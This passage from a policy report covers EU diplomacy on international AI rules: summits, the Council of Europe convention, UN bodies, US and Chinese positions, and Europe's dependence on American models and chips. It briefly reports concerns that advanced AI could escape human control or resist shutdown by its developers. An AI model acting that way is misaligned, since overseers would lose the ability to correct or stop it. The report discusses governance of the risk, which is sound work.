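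The summit produced no decision on either subject. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, who took part, said leaders had only set out positions of principle, according to Income Magazine's *Nicușor Dan*. He described a difficult discussion about who is responsible for an accident that follows when several AI systems act in a chain without human control over each of them.

Costa's own statement was mostly about money and the EU's next long-term budget. He also argued that experience with the AI Act allows the EU to help shape global standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). He did not call for the non-proliferation agreement that Parliament had endorsed the day before. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that leaders will discuss AI again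 on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen castle in Belgium. In early December, Costa again called for regulation and international cooperation as part of a "human-centred approach", according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns*.

### The channels that already exist

The EU already takes part in many international discussions of AI. The table compares the main ones that include several countries.

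| Channel | United States | China | Loss of control | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Signed | No | Only through general duties to manage risk | Members must have measures for identifying it |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | UN member | UN member | Open to study and discussion | Open to study and discussion |
| AI summits since 2023 | Yes | Yes | Named in the 2023 declaration | Named in the 2023 declaration |
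| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes | No | Shared methods for testing models | Research on AI-generated content |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Yes | No | The voluntary code mentions self-replication | The voluntary code mentions watermarks |
| G20 | Yes | Yes | General principles | General principles |

Of these, only the convention can legally bind countries. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI governance and lists the United States, the UK, Canada, Israel and Ukraine among the signatories. The European Parliament approved it in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

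That report's headline refers to the EU's signature, but the EU had already signed in 2024. CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026) explains that the vote concerned conclusion, the later step by which the EU becomes a full party. The United States also signed, under President Biden, but a signature alone doesn't oblige a country to follow a treaty's rules.

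The convention is designed to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds public authorities and companies acting for them, but governments can choose how to address risks from other companies. It doesn't cover national defence. It also leaves out most research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test like OpenAI's in July would therefore raise much the same question about coverage as under the AI Act.

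The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, has gone further than the convention. One of its texts says that a "super" AI could escape human control with disastrous consequences, and warns of tension between competing states. The assembly can put pressure on governments but can't change the treaty.

The UN has the widest membership. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports that representatives of more than 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in July. The Dialogue's companion body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews evidence but doesn't write rules. Viola told the Geneva meeting that political debate about AI was outpacing the evidence, and insisted that the Panel must work without outside pressure. An agreed account of the evidence would help, because governments that agree on how probable a danger is are more likely to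 accept the same limits. But the Dialogue has too many participants to be a good place for the United States and China to settle detailed inspection rules.

The most useful text may be the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China and the EU all signed at a UK summit in November 2023. It warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the EU's legislators put the same words into recital 110 of the AI Act. All three have therefore acknowledged the problem in writing, though they accepted no duty to address it. The next American administration was less willing, and did not join China in signing the final declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025.

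The summits also give the EU a place to promote its own methods. At the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, one session discussed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a possible model for international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, explained how the Code had involved civil society and others. Several large American developers have signed the Code, so it already has some international reach without a treaty. Governments could use its definition of loss of control instead of negotiating a new one.

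Each of the bilateral talks on AI has left out one of the three parties. The EU and the United States worked on shared AI terminology and risk assessment in their Trade and Technology Council, which last met under President Biden in April 2024. The EU and China discussed AI in a high-level digital dialogue in 2023. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only those decisions and doesn't address whether developers can shut down their models.

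Agius Saliba's forum could negotiate in more detail than the UN can, because it would be a small group that includes the United States, China and the EU. But the G20 already includes all three, and governments might prefer to set up a working group there.

### Washington's opposition

The American government has been hostile to international regulation for most of Trump's second term. At the Paris summit, Vice-President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (McNamara, 2025, *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI*). He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That position would rule out the kind of inspection agency Voss wants.

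The American position now looks less fixed. Trump's September accord with six AI companies, which includes outside audits, suggests that the administration accepts some checking of advanced models. But it may accept American auditors and still refuse foreign ones. A European proposal would have a better chance if it started with the audits that companies have already promised and called for each country to recognise the others' results.

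Disputes over EU fines make it harder to discuss such an agreement with the United States. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under competition law, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In December it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The Trump administration then barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States. None of these cases concerned loss of control, but an American official may see an international AI inspector as another way for Europeans to fine American companies.

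European governments feel the pressure too. McNamara wrote in June 2025 that the pressure had complicated work on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. He linked it to Poland's call to pause the application of parts of the AI Act and to some governments' fears of new trade disputes. The code was finished a month later and still required signatories to assess the risk of loss of control.

### Distrust of China

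Von der Leyen's September speech made cooperation with China sound unlikely. In its opening, she described "an openly hostile world" (von der Leyen, 2026, *State of the Union 2026 Address*). She warned, without naming countries, that powerful hacking models would soon be in the hands of "adversaries who see the world very differently from us". She was explicit about China when she discussed trade. The EU's deficit with China has reached €1 billion a day, and Europe depends on China for more than 80% of its supply of many critical raw materials, according to insider.gr's *Λάιεν* (2026).

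Distrust is a reason to insist on verification, but it doesn't make an agreement impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while each had missiles aimed at the other. China has also shown some interest in international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, and the Chinese safety framework published that September warned that AI might compete with people for control. Such statements are easy to make, and China might favour an organisation that it could dominate. McNamara's talks would at least be a way to find out whether Chinese and European officials mean the same thing by loss of control.

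If like-minded partners such as the EU, Canada and the UK develop methods for evaluating and verifying models without China, Chinese officials may later reject those methods as foreign. But if China joins too early, the partners may not want to share what they know about dangerous capabilities. They could share with China their methods for testing whether a developer can shut down its model, but not their methods for testing how well the model can hack.

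### Dependence on American technology

Europe relies on foreign suppliers for the technology it wants to regulate. According to InfoCom, the European Council's preparatory note for Dublin lists computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and AI software as areas of dependence. In May 2026 the main groups in Parliament warned about dependence on models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026). By then the Commission had met Anthropic several times but still had no access to Mythos, as Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) reports.

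The AI Office's new powers help it get access to models for safety checks, but they do not secure Europe's supply of American models. In June, the American government used export controls on two Anthropic models. A European negotiator would have to consider that if it used them again during a dispute over an AI treaty, European companies that had built products on American models would be among the first to suffer.

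The Commission wants to spend more. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that Europe would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, while the EU expects to mobilise about €30 billion for seven large computing centres, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Those centres might give Europe more independence and a stronger voice, as Kokalari wants, but they could also make it another competitor in the race that Parliament wants to restrain. A treaty to restrain the race might then have to limit European developers too, and the governments paying for the centres would want to know this before signing.

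Others also depend on Europe, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chip factories use to produce the most advanced AI chips. The American government has pressed the Netherlands for years to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so it clearly values European cooperation. If governments decided to verify an AI agreement by tracking chips, they would need to know which factories could make them, and could sensibly start with records of where ASML's machines went.
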